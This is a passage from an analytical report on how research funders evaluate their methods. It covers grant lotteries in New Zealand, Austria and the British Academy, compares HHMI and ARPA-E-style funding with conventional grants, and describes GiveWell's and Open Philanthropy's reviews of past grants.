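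The equation holds within a single draw in which everyone has the same odds. Suppose half the entrants win in one year and a tenth win in the next. If she pools the two years, most of the winners will come from the first year and will have had longer to publish, so she should compare winners and losers within each year. Redrawing can also make some proposals more likely to win than others. Leeds, for example, planned to repeat its draw if the result favoured a privileged group.

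Lottery losers, like applicants who narrowly miss a cut-off, may still get money, and 1000 Ideas lets them enter the next call with the same idea. To compare the two groups, a funder must keep a list of everyone who entered and follow the losers as carefully as the winners. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues similarly say in *Research funder's handbook* that trying something new isn't an experiment unless the funder also sets up a way to learn from it.

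### The New Zealand trial

In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding some of its grants by lottery after an initial round of peer review. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared the winners and losers, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years.

| Outcome | Winners' rate divided by losers' rate | 95 percent credible interval |
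|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the grant made no difference. Winners published 5 percent less than losers and had 6 percent more citations, but both credible intervals are very wide. Given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95 percent probability that the grants' effect on publications was between a reduction of a third and an increase of 39 percent. If the probabilities follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 percent chance that the grants increased publications.

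Barnett and colleagues conclude that there was "no clear impact of funding on research outputs", which is not evidence that the grants had no impact. Philip Clarke, a co-author, calls the results inconclusive and describes the study as a proof of concept in a notice from HERC, the health economics centre at Oxford.

The intervals are wide because the trial could reliably detect only large effects. At the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, a study this precise would reliably detect only a rise in publications of about 68 percent or more. If the other conditions stayed the same, detecting a 20 percent rise would take roughly 720 researchers, and a 10 percent rise about 2,600. Many useful grants might raise output by only 10 or 20 percent. The New Zealand trial can rule out a doubling of output, but it can't rule out a smaller rise that would still be worthwhile.

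The trial also measured only the early part of each researcher's output. Highly novel papers tend to gain citations late, so even a much larger trial could miss some of the value of a grant if it stopped after four years.

### Questions a trial can realistically answer

The New Zealand trial tested the effect of funding, but comparing the winners and losers of a draw can't show whether a lottery chooses better projects than a committee. To test that, a funder would have to randomly assign proposals to either a committee or a lottery, and then compare the projects funded through each.

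Stafford and colleagues show that whether such a trial is feasible depends mainly on what it measures. They imagine a call that receives 100 applications, each with three investigators and four reviews, and funds ten of them.

| What the trial measures | What it counts | Number available |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' diversity or their views of the lottery | Applicants | 300 |
| Novelty and ambition of proposals | Applications | 100 |
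| Reviewers' workload and consistency | Reviews | 400 |
| Productivity of funded projects | Awards | 10 |

A single funding call might be enough to show whether a new procedure saves reviewers' time, but it would reveal almost nothing about the quality of the research. Exceptional advances are the hardest outcome to study because they are rare and take a long time to recognise.

Stafford and colleagues also give an example based on a British programme that funds research on health treatments. They suppose that a lottery would increase the benefit to patients by 0.4 standard deviations, which they regard as a moderate effect. A trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting that effect would need 132 funded studies chosen by lottery and 132 by committee. If one application in five succeeds, that requires 1,320 applications. They assume that the funder's panels can contribute 180 suitable applications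 a year, so allocating the money takes 7.3 years. (They describe four panels with 60 each, which would total 240 a year and shorten this to 5.5 years.) They allow another ten years for the research to reach patients, so the answer would arrive around year 17.

Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many applications, and allocation alone would take about 29 years. Stafford and colleagues recommend that several funders recruit together, which could be faster. The direct cost might be only about £1 million, since the funder would have given out the grants anyway.

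A cheaper option is a shadow experiment, in which the committee makes its decisions as usual and the evaluator works out what a lottery among the same proposals would have produced. Suppose women lead 40 of 100 fundable proposals, and the committee funds ten, only one of them led by a woman. A lottery would select four led by women on average, and one or none in only about 4 percent of draws, so the committee's choices would be unusual enough to investigate. But a shadow experiment can't show whether a real lottery would attract different applicants, or how projects selected only by the hypothetical lottery would have turned out, since nobody funds them.

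Merle Jacob, who studies research policy and reviewed the paper, called trials of this kind "a solution in search of a problem", because funders have different aims and the paper did not make clear which aim its example was supposed to serve. She also pointed out that a trial covers only the people who choose to apply.

### What happened in 1000 Ideas

By 2025 the Austrian programme had funded 107 of 1,135 applications. In an evaluation commissioned by the fund, Vingre and colleagues make several claims about the lottery, but most of their comparisons are not between randomly assigned groups.

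In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre concludes that the lottery makes funding depend less on past citations and more on novelty. Vingre and colleagues measured novelty by how far applicants' earlier publications combined unusual fields. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 2 percentage point lower chance of funding outside the draw, but a 10.5 percentage point higher chance inside it. A better citation record made almost no difference outside the draw, but was associated with a 15.8 percentage point lower chance inside it.

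A lottery can remove a committee's preference for well-cited researchers from the final decision. But a fair draw can't favour novelty or penalise citations, so the 10.5 and 15.8 points must have another explanation, such as chance in a small group or differences between years in who entered and how many won. Vingre and colleagues regard these results as only indicative because so few proposals reached the draw. The jury decided which proposals entered the draw, so comparing them with those outside it is not a randomised comparison.

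The evaluation also found that the 1000 Ideas programme's results varied more than those of the fund's conventional grants, as measured by the standard deviation of citations after adjusting for field and other factors.

| | 1000 Ideas | Conventional grants |
|---|---|---|
| Funded applicants | 3.01 | 2.45 |
| Unfunded applicants | 2.97 | 2.52 |

Vingre and colleagues attribute the wider spread to the programme rather than its applicants, because the difference between the two programmes was statistically significant only among funded applicants. But the difference among unfunded applicants was about four-fifths as large, so much of the extra spread may come from the kind of researcher who applies to 1000 Ideas. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because researchers chose which programme to apply to and the grants differ in size and length.

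Vingre writes in her summary that around a quarter of awardees reported that their projects had not met their original objectives. In the evaluation itself, the figure is 21 percent of 56 respondents, but another 45 percent said their projects were still running. Excluding those, the failure rate is 38 percent. Several people whose original plan had failed still described useful results, and one wrote that they "got nearly everything wrong" in the proposal but made surprising discoveries.

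The evaluators interpret the failures as a sign that the programme supports risky research. They may be right, but a programme that chose poor projects would also have many failures. In the survey, 57 percent of applicants whom the jury chose outright strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46 percent of those in the draw and 40 percent of those rejected earlier. Only 30 respondents had been chosen outright, so these differences are uncertain, but they give no reason to think that the lottery funded risky ideas that the jury was too cautious to choose.

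The randomised comparison would follow the winners and losers of each year's draw. For example, 56 percent of awardees said their project would not have happened without the grant, and the comparison could test this by showing what happened to the losers' similar ideas. The evaluation's main estimates instead compare all funded applicants with all unfunded ones, or with holders of conventional grants. With roughly ten winners drawn in each of five calls, the randomised comparison would probably be about as imprecise as New Zealand's. FWF plans to continue the programme, budget permitting, and to keep the option of a draw, so the sample should grow.

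### Who applies to the British Academy

The British Academy introduced a lottery for its Small Research Grants in 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70 percent and that around 60 percent of them pass the quality threshold. The latest round drew more than 1,100 applications, up from about 600 before the change.

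The mix of applicants changed too. Before the lottery, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13 percent of applications and won 11 percent of awards. Afterwards, they submitted 19 percent and won 17 percent. Most of the increase in their share of awards came from the increase in applications, because they would have won about 16 percent if their success rate relative to everyone else had stayed the same. The share of awards going to researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, including independent ones, rose only from 85 to 87 percent.

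A simple before-and-after comparison can't show that the lottery attracted the new applicants, because something else might have changed at the same time. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, therefore also used data from two of the Academy's fellowship schemes. They estimate that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the Academy did not choose at random which scheme to change, and Emond works for the Academy.

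Attracting more applicants also has drawbacks. If the number of awards stays the same, a 70 percent increase in applicants reduces their average chance of winning by about 40 percent. Assessors, whose workload the Academy had hoped to reduce, also have more proposals to check, although each check may take less time.

The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see what the research produced. Barnett and Clarke, who worked on the New Zealand trial, are analysing the results. If 60 percent of 1,100 applications pass the threshold, one round puts 660 proposals into the draw, so the trial could eventually give a much more precise estimate of what a small grant achieves.

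### Objections about quality and fairness

In the 1000 Ideas survey, about half of unfunded applicants and nearly half of awardees thought a lottery increases the risk of funding poor research. Supporters reply that reviewers have already removed the poor proposals and can't reliably rank the rest. The low agreement between separate panels supports the second claim. But NIH reviewers' scores predicted citations to some extent, and a lottery over a wide range of scores would discard that information.

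The risk to quality depends on how many proposals enter the draw. Using a lottery to break ties between six similar proposals sacrifices very little quality, but drawing among 60 percent of all applicants could sacrifice more. A larger draw is also a better experiment, so a funder has to weigh what it would learn against how much of its reviewers' judgement it would give up.

Some applicants think it unfair to lose by chance after putting so much work into a proposal. One at Leeds was frustrated that a lower-scoring proposal could win when theirs did not. Many people interviewed about 1000 Ideas argued that competitive funding often contains "hidden randomness" anyway, since the result can depend on small differences between reviewers. Vingre notes that a lottery makes this randomness explicit. That is a good argument for using a lottery when reviewers can't tell proposals apart. It doesn't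 justify rejecting a proposal that really was better, which is another reason to keep the draw narrow. Holding the lottery first reduces the wasted work, but it means turning away ideas that no expert has read.

A lottery also doesn't remove bias from the earlier decision about which proposals are good enough. Asian and Asian British researchers still win a slightly smaller share of the British Academy's awards than of its applications. A fair draw could cause this gap only by chance, so any systematic cause must lie in the threshold or the proposals. In Austria, reviewers don't see applicants' names, but one told the evaluators that only seven other people could do the work in their field, so they could sometimes guess who had applied.

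Applicants' acceptance of a lottery depends partly on whether they receive funding. In the Austrian survey, 81 percent of awardees and 57 percent of unfunded applicants found the lottery acceptable for 1000 Ideas. Many respondents were less willing to accept a lottery for larger grants, where they thought an applicant's record should count. Funders also need to explain the procedure better. Fewer than half of the unfunded Austrian applicants knew about the lottery when they applied, and one applicant at Leeds asked how the AI model behind the draw had been trained, although the draw used a short script that put six numbers in random order.

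### The choice of field

Even a very large lottery measures only the effect of funding on proposals like those in the draw. It doesn't show what proposals rejected before the draw would have achieved, or how much difference funding made to projects that a jury chose outright. It also can't show whether the funder was right to support that kind of research.

Suppose a funder draws lots among 400 proposals for treating a disease by one method, and the winners publish 30 percent more papers than the losers. The grants clearly led to more papers. But the method might never cure anyone, in which case the money would have done more good elsewhere. Comparing the winners with the losers can't show this, because both groups were pursuing the same method.

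A funder could hold separate draws in two fields and compare how much a grant adds in each. This would require many more proposals and a measure that is comparable across the two fields, which citations are not. It would also show only the value of a few more grants in an existing field. A decision to build up a new field affects who enters it, what they learn from one another and whether other funders follow. These effects reach the losers of a draw as well as the winners, so comparing the two groups could miss them.

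## Comparing HHMI and DARPA-style funding with conventional grants

Two American organisations have moved further from conventional grants than funders that add a lottery, whose winners still receive an ordinary grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private philanthropy founded in 1953, supports biomedical scientists for years at a time and lets them choose what to work on. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958, hires technical experts to design research programmes and direct the teams that carry them out. Both have a reputation for unusually important research, and several governments have copied DARPA. Whether copying either organisation is worthwhile depends on how much of its success came from the way it funds research rather than from the people and fields it chose.

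### Three ways to pay for research

The usual comparison is with project grants from the NIH.

| | NIH project grant | HHMI | DARPA-style agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it funds | A project the applicant proposes | A person | A programme of several projects with one technical goal |
| Typical duration | 3 to 5 years | 5 years in the 1990s, renewable | 3 to 5 years |
| Early failure | Can cost the scientist renewal | HHMI tolerates it and rewards long-term success | The agency accepts that programmes may fail, but managers can end a weak project early |
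| Who decides | Panels of outside scientists | A panel picks the person, who picks the research | A programme manager |

In a presentation titled *ARPA*, Fuchs (2019) contrasted HHMI and DARPA by where the ideas come from and who controls the work. HHMI investigators supply the ideas and control the work, while at DARPA the ideas serve a mission and the programme staff have the power. Compared with the NIH, HHMI gives scientists more freedom and DARPA gives them less, so although people often describe both as high-risk funding, evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

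The argument for HHMI's approach is that scientists avoid risky projects when a single failure could cost them their laboratories. Suppose a scientist has an 80 percent chance of success with a familiar project and a 20 percent chance with a new idea that would be worth ten times as much. The new idea has 2.5 times the expected value, but if one failure would close her laboratory, she will probably choose the familiar project because it is more likely to succeed. The economist Pierre Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher has to believe that "short-term failure will not be punished."

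### HHMI investigators and early-career prize winners

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested this argument by comparing 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and worked under ordinary NIH funding. They chose prizewinners because HHMI picks people who are already outstanding, which would make a comparison with typical NIH grantees useless.

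Even these groups differed, so Azoulay and colleagues weighted the scientists in them. They used characteristics such as earlier publications to estimate each scientist's probability *p* of an HHMI appointment, known as a propensity score. Each appointee got a weight of 1/*p* and everyone else a weight of 1/(1 − *p*), so appointees with modest records and prize winners with records good enough for HHMI counted most.

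An invented example shows how the weights work. Twenty scientists have brilliant records and 100 have good ones, and HHMI appoints ten from each group. Each brilliant scientist then publishes four top papers and each good one two, whether or not HHMI appoints them. Without weights, appointees average 3 top papers and the others 2.2, even though appointment had no effect. Brilliant scientists had a 50 percent chance of appointment, so each gets a weight of 2. Good scientists had a 10 percent chance, so each appointee among them gets a weight of 10 and each of the others about 1.1. With these weights, the appointees and the others each represent 20 brilliant scientists and 100 good ones, so both average 2.33 top papers.

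Azoulay and colleagues also compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of differences between the groups that stay the same over time.

HHMI appointees published an estimated 39 percent more papers than they would have as ordinary grantees, and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. They also had 35 percent more flops, defined as papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, adjusted for age. The keywords on their papers were newer than the comparison group's and changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

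Azoulay and colleagues reasonably take the flops as a sign that the appointees were making riskier bets and were not just rising stars, but the increase in flops is less striking than it looks. If total output rose by 39 percent and flops by 35 percent, the share of papers that flopped stayed about the same, while the share in the top 1 percent rose by about 40 percent. A rising star who took no extra risks would normally have a smaller share of flops, so the result still fits bolder research. It also fits the possibility that the appointees' best work improved for some other reason while their minor papers stayed minor.

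### What matching cannot remove

Weights can balance the groups only on what the researchers measured. An HHMI panel also hears about unpublished results, reads the opinions of colleagues, and tries to find people whose best work lies ahead. If the panel has any skill at this, its appointees would have improved more than the prize winners even without HHMI. Comparing changes over time doesn't solve this problem, because the unmeasured difference is in how fast people improve.

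It is possible to work out how large this hidden difference would have to be. Suppose some scientists are about to make a breakthrough that will multiply their output of top papers by *r*, with or without HHMI. If a share *q*₁ of the appointees and *q*₀ of the weighted comparison group are in this position, selection alone multiplies the appointees' relative output by

[1 + *q*₁(*r* − 1)] / [1 + *q*₀(*r* − 1)].

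With *r* = 3, selection would explain the whole 96 percent if about 90 percent of appointees were about to break through but only 20 percent of equally accomplished prize winners were. No panel is likely to select that well. If the shares were 50 and 20 percent, which seems possible, selection would account for an increase of 43 percent, and HHMI's true effect would be about 37 percent. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that HHMI has some effect, but the size of that effect is much less certain than the 96 percent estimate suggests.

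The change in topics is harder to explain by talent alone, since a talented scientist can keep working on the same subject. But a panel that likes new directions could have picked people who were already about to change topics.

Even the part of the difference that HHMI caused may have little to do with tolerating failure. Investigators got money, time, freedom and prestige together, and they could still apply for NIH grants. Prestige may also attract extra citations to their papers. A funder that copied only the longer grant period, or that offered HHMI's terms to scientists of ordinary ability, might not get the same result.

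### DARPA's list of successes

The case for DARPA usually starts with its most famous projects, such as the ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe how the model has spread to other parts of the US government over the past two decades. They identify its key elements as a flexible organisation and programme directors with the authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. They think the model suits research with a practical mission on young technologies, when the existing system for developing them works badly. These are plausible claims about how DARPA works, but its successes alone can't show that these elements were responsible.

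Accounts of DARPA's record that cite the ARPANET seldom mention Strategic Computing, a programme begun in 1983 that spent about $1 billion over a decade and fell well short of its goals for machine intelligence. A fair comparison would need to count the successes and failures of all DARPA's programmes and those of other funders, per dollar, over the same years.

Other funders backed many of the same fields. The ARPANET used packet switching, which breaks messages into small blocks and sends them separately. Paul Baran had worked on the idea at the RAND Corporation with Air Force money, and Donald Davies developed it independently at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Large computer networks would probably have arrived without DARPA, though they might have come later or worked differently. DARPA deserves credit for that difference, which is much smaller than the value of the internet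 and much harder to estimate.

DARPA also works for a military that can buy what it develops. An agency that funds batteries depends on carmakers and power companies to buy them. Even if the DARPA model were responsible for every success on DARPA's list, it could still do worse elsewhere.

### Start-ups funded by ARPA-E

The US government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) in 2009 to apply DARPA's model to energy. ARPA-E left better records for evaluators because it funded many small companies at once and published the names of some it turned down.

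*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,287 American clean-technology companies that were at most five years old in 2010. ARPA-E funded 25 of them that year. The study compared those 25 with companies that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly "encouraged", companies funded by an older energy office called EERE, and all the remaining start-ups.

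Simple averages would have been misleading because 56 percent of the ARPA-E companies already had venture capital and 56 percent had filed a patent, compared with 18 percent and 38 percent of the rejected companies. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for these differences and repeated the analysis with coarsened exact matching, which compares only companies that share chosen characteristics. Here, companies had to be in the same sub-sector (of 19) and age group (of three), and match on whether they had a patent and whether they had venture capital. Of the 25 ARPA-E companies, 23 had matches, and the matched sample contained 238 companies.

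The table converts the study's matched estimates into rates, with the remaining start-ups as 1.

| Group | Patents filed, 2011–2014 | Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Rejected but encouraged | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| EERE | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The ARPA-E companies clearly filed patents at a higher rate than the remaining start-ups (confidence interval 1.5 to 3.2 times). Their apparent advantage in raising venture capital could easily be chance, since the confidence interval for it, 0.7 to 5.1, includes 1, which would mean no difference. They were also no more likely to survive, be bought or go public. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that ARPA-E had not fully solved the "valley of death", the stage at which a technology works but can't yet attract enough money to reach the market.

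The ARPA-E companies did much better in business than the rejected applicants. This is the comparison closest to a funding cut-off, but ARPA-E gave applicants no scores that would show who came close. The rejected applicants were also an unusual group, drawn from an "encouraged" list of about 100 projects, or 18 percent of the rejected applications. Companies joined the list by agreeing to publish a description of their technology so that they could make useful connections, and a company that had already found an investor had less reason to do that. The list may therefore contain unusually many companies that were struggling to raise money, which would make ARPA-E's winners look better by comparison.

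The patent comparison with rejected applicants is also less stable than the summary of the paper implies. In the matched sample, the ARPA-E companies' patenting rate was an estimated 3.7 times that of the rejected applicants. In the full sample, with adjustments but no matching, the estimate falls to about 1.4 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

Goldstein and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the award from ARPA-E's skill at choosing companies. Earlier research found that funding decisions depended mainly on the programme director's judgement rather than on reviewers' scores or visible features of the company, and an evaluator can't match companies on a judgement that nobody recorded. The EERE companies got public money without filing more patents, which is evidence against money being the whole explanation, but they also worked on different technologies. ARPA-E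 funded nine energy-storage companies and one solar company, while EERE funded eight solar companies.

The extra patents might not mean extra inventions either. ARPA-E celebrates patents, and its directors can change or end an award, so companies had a reason to file. The patent advantage remained when Goldstein and colleagues gave more weight to patents that later patents cited, which suggests that trivial filings don't fully explain it.

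Goldstein and colleagues argue that even if the directors were just good at picking inventive companies, that would be valuable, because the results of research are notoriously hard to predict. But a new agency that copied ARPA-E's active management could get nothing from it if the advantage came from a few directors' judgement. Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* also notes that the 25 start-ups belonged to a first cohort of 60 awardees, so the study leaves out more than half of them.

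### The National Academies' assessment

Congress had asked for a broader evaluation. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) covered the agency's first six years and assessed whether it was on course to fulfil its mission of overcoming "long-term and high-risk technological barriers" in energy. The committee used case studies and looked at whether projects had engaged with the market, whether attitudes in the energy industry had changed, and whether new communities of researchers had formed.

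A National Academies committee assessed ARPA-E favourably, according to *ARPA-E Making Progress Toward Achieving Mission, Says New Assessment* (2017). It found that the agency had funded research that nobody else was supporting at the time, and that some projects had since attracted other money. But the committee thought it unreasonable to expect ARPA-E to have fully met its goals in so few years and on its budget. Ambrose (2017), in *National Academies Report Affirms ARPA-E's Early Progress*, summarised the verdict as clear progress and sound practices, but too early to tell whether the agency would achieve its long-term aim. The Trump administration was trying to abolish ARPA-E at the time, arguing that private companies were better placed to fund such work.

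The most useful finding is that nobody else was funding the research, because it bears on what would have happened without ARPA-E. It doesn't prove that the projects would have ended, since a company that fails to get a grant can keep looking for money. Goldstein and colleagues cite supporting evidence from the US Government Accountability Office. Investment firms told the office that they generally avoid unproven technologies, and one public company said its managers required a return of at least 20 percent a year. Together, these findings make it likely that ARPA-E changed what some companies worked on. They don't show that the changes were worth the money, and case studies of projects chosen because they were interesting would not reveal how many others had achieved nothing.

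### ARIA and the problem of judging a new agency

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has the same difficulty at an earlier stage. The law that created it in 2022 lets it give special weight to research with a high risk of failure. ARIA (2025) said in its corporate plan that transformational breakthroughs need the right conditions, including capabilities and communities, and that it was building them. Ilan Gur, then its chief executive, wrote that ARIA was working on "decadal timescales" but that early signs supported its founding belief that Britain had the talent and institutions for the task.

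The National Academies also looked for new communities, which are a sensible early sign but a weak proxy for breakthroughs, because £1 million for almost any subject will bring together people who work on it. Nobody yet knows whether the communities ARIA creates lead to breakthroughs more often than those that form around conventional grants.

Grove (2026), in *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, asked how Aria could prove its worth while other British research funding was being cut back and redirected. One example was a £69 million programme to build tools that interact with the brain's circuits. Jacques Carolan, who leads it, put the cost of brain disorders in Britain at about £4.4 billion for the health service and £100 billion for the wider economy. Saving 1 percent of that once would be worth about £1 billion, 15 times the programme's budget,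 so a 7 percent chance of doing so would justify the money. This is the usual reasoning of hits-based giving, and it may well be right, but the same calculation would justify almost any programme aimed at a large enough problem.

ARIA must report to Parliament every year. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) covers the twelve months to March 2026, while the results Gur had in mind may take ten years or more. Yearly reports are a good way to check spending and whether programmes are following their plans. For anyone to evaluate its choices later, ARIA would also need to keep the proposals it turned down, along with its directors' reasons and estimates of the odds.

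### Which differences the model can explain

The evidence is strongest for HHMI. Its appointees' research changed in quality and direction, and selection would have to be implausibly good to explain all of the change. Some of the change therefore probably comes from the HHMI package, though the study can't isolate the effect of each part.

The evidence supports the claim that ARPA-E's companies differ from similar start-ups in patenting, but it isn't strong enough to say confidently that ARPA-E's model caused the difference. Business results show no clear difference, except when ARPA-E's companies are compared with a group of rejected companies that may have been unusually weak. DARPA's record provides good examples of what its kind of management can do, but almost no evidence of how often that management does better than a conventional grant.

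Funders could learn more by choosing their grantees first and then varying the terms at random. HHMI could give half of its new investigators a longer appointment, and an ARPA-style agency could manage half of its projects closely and leave the rest alone. Because each funder would choose its grantees before assigning the terms, its skill at selecting them could not explain a difference between the halves. Neither funder would have to support anyone it thought second-rate. However, such an experiment would need far more than one cohort. With 25 companies, Goldstein and colleagues could not distinguish a 30 percent fall in venture capital from a fivefold rise.

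## How funders review their own past grants

Few funders run experiments on themselves, but any funder can check whether an old grant did what they expected. A lookback compares a funder's original estimate of what a grant would achieve with a later re-estimate of what it did achieve. GiveWell published its first two lookbacks in July 2025. Both cover health programmes in Nigeria that reach large numbers of children, so GiveWell had far more data than most funders can expect.

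### Recalculating a vaccination grant

New Incentives is a charity that gives caregivers in northern Nigeria small cash payments for bringing infants to routine vaccinations. In 2020 GiveWell recommended a grant of $16.8 million, usually rounded to $17 million, for work in three states from 2021 to 2023. GiveWell (2025) shows the steps behind the original estimate. At $38 per child, the money would enrol about 442,000 children. About 67 percent of them would get their vaccinations anyway, so the payments would protect only the other 33 percent. Without vaccines, 4.4 percent of children would die of the relevant diseases before the age of five, and the vaccines would prevent 57 percent of those deaths:

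442,000 × 0.33 × 0.044 × 0.57 ≈ 3,660 deaths averted.

GiveWell then added 40 percent for deaths prevented later in life and subtracted 13 percent for the grant's effect on what other funders would do. Smaller adjustments brought the total to about 4,300. For the lookback, GiveWell updated each step with what it had learned since.

| | Estimate in 2020 | Estimate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child enrolled | $38 | $18 |
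| Children who would get vaccinated anyway | 67% | 76% |
| Risk that an unvaccinated child dies before five | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Share of those deaths that vaccines prevent | 57% | 55% |
| Deaths averted, after adjustments | 4,297 | 7,937 |
| Cost per death averted | $3,910 | $2,117 |
| Value compared with giving poor people cash | 11 times | 25 times |

Most of the improvement comes from the lower cost, which is also the best-documented figure because New Incentives reports its spending and enrolments. Nobody counted deaths, and the estimated risk of death rose partly because GiveWell had newer disease estimates for each state and partly because it changed an assumption about deaths that vaccines prevent indirectly by improving children's general health. The 76 percent is also an assumption, since GiveWell has no comparison data from areas without the programme. If the true figure were 82 percent,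 the estimates of children protected and deaths averted would both fall by a quarter.

GiveWell hasn't investigated in depth why the cost fell. It suggests that fixed costs were spread over more children, that New Incentives found savings, and that the Nigerian currency lost value, so each dollar bought more. The explanation matters for judging the original decision, because a careful funder might have predicted economies of scale, but a falling currency would be luck. The currency's steep fall began only in June 2023, when most of the grant period was over, so it probably explains only part of the drop in cost.

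In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Alex Cohen, whose team leads the lookbacks, recalled that New Incentives had hovered around the funding bar when GiveWell first considered it. He thinks turning it down would have been a mistake. GiveWell's estimate for New Incentives turned out to be wrong by a factor of two, and with an error that large, a programme estimated at 8 times the value of cash could actually be above a bar of 10.

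In the other lookback described in *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, GiveWell concluded that a grant had done less good than expected. The $7.5 million grant to Helen Keller Intl paid for vitamin A supplements in five more Nigerian states. GiveWell had expected the $5.5 million spent in the first two years to avert 2,200 deaths, and now thinks it averted about 450. Its estimate of the programme's value fell from 24 times that of cash to between 2 and 11 times, depending on the state. New data suggested that fewer children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had assumed, and that more children would have received supplements without the campaigns.

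None of this means that Helen Keller Intl did its job badly. Following new estimates in 2022, the charity withdrew from two states soon after starting there, which may have strained its relations with local governments and contributed to a later fall in coverage. As one lesson from this, GiveWell now plans to learn more about how charities intend to leave.

### When the grantee's monitoring was wrong

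In January 2022 GiveWell recommended up to $64.7 million for Evidence Action's work in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. The charity installs chlorine dispensers beside rural water points. By the end of 2023 it was running about 53,000 dispensers, slightly more than planned. Its own monitoring showed a chlorination rate of 56 percent, compared with a forecast of 55. On these figures alone, the grant appeared to be going almost exactly to plan.

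A separate study in Kenya, which GiveWell had also funded, found much less chlorine in people's water. The two sets of data covered different times and only some of the same villages, so Evidence Action ran a fairer comparison in 69 Kenyan villages, repeating its usual survey while outside interviewers tried to visit every household. The census implied that about 40 percent fewer people used the dispensers than Evidence Action had believed.

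In September 2025, GiveWell's *Lookback* applied that reduction to Kenya and a guessed reduction of 25 percent to the other two countries. This lowered the grant's estimated value from 7 times that of cash to 5 times. The guess was far too hopeful. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* reports that an independent survey in Uganda and Malawi found roughly 2 million users instead of 5 million.

GiveWell believes several smaller errors caused the gap. For example, staff measured chlorine by matching a water sample to a colour wheel, which takes some judgement, and they seem to have departed from the written rules for choosing households. Such errors multiply, so four that each inflated the count by a quarter would make it 1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4 times the true figure, which is almost the whole gap.

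GiveWell did not renew its funding in Uganda and Malawi. It had already decided not to renew in Kenya, mainly because its funding bar had risen. Evidence Action's *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard* says the charity will leave Malawi and cut its work in Uganda to 55 percent of its current reach.

GiveWell still thinks the 2022 grant was the right decision given what it knew then, although it probably wouldn't make the full grant again knowing what it knows now. These judgements are compatible because only the first is about how good the decision was at the time. But GiveWell also says it should have paid for independent checks earlier. That is a fair criticism of the original decision, since the weakness of letting a charity measure its own results was already visible in 2022. GiveWell's recent safe-water grants all include outside surveys.

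The same weakness could affect the good news about New Incentives, whose enrolment figures come from its own staff. GiveWell estimates that repeat enrolments of the same child rose from 5 percent in 2020 to about 11 percent in 2023. It planned an outside review of the charity's monitoring.

GiveWell measured the effect on deaths more directly for a 2023 grant that paid for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Net campaigns reached the provinces at different times, so GiveWell's researchers compared children born just before a campaign with those born just after. They estimated that the nets reduced child deaths by about 25 percent, close to the original forecast. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than an updated model, but it can't show whether someone else would have paid for the nets.

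### Grants for research and influence

The comparison is harder when a grant is meant to change what other people do. GiveWell funded Results for Development to advise the Tanzanian government on treating childhood pneumonia. The share of health facilities with amoxicillin in stock rose from about half in 2017 to about 90 percent in 2022, but the government had wanted to increase supply anyway. GiveWell therefore looked at medicines the project had not targeted, and found that their supply generally rose more slowly. That suggests the advice helped, unless the government would have prioritized amoxicillin without it.

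Research and advocacy grants often lack even a comparison like this. Open Philanthropy originally expected to review each grant in depth, as it planned to do with its grant to OpenAI. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis 2018) explains why it changed its mind. Detailed reports can show that a grantee spent the money as promised. But a campaign group can do everything it promised and still fail to change the law, and under hits-based giving a single failure is weak evidence that the grant was a mistake.

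Staff held informal calls with grantees about every six months and recorded any updates, lessons and impact. An update was news that raised or lowered the staff's expectations for the grant. A lesson changed how they thought about giving, and impact meant a major change in the world that they were fairly confident was good or bad.

Open Philanthropy funded a programme that aimed to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, but it helped only 58. American farms were less interested than Open Philanthropy had expected, and it ended the funding. Two of the farms then secured 59 visas without its support, so Open Philanthropy may have stopped too soon, or its help may no longer have been necessary.

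Davis was right about single failures, but a funder can also dismiss a long run of failures as expected unless it writes down each grant's odds of success in advance and compares them with the combined results.

### How accurate were the staff's predictions?

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote down odds for many grants, and Prieto (2022) checked them in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* By March 2022, the staff had made 2,850 predictions, such as a 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. Of the 1,345 predictions that were ready for scoring, they had marked 743 as true or false.

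Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

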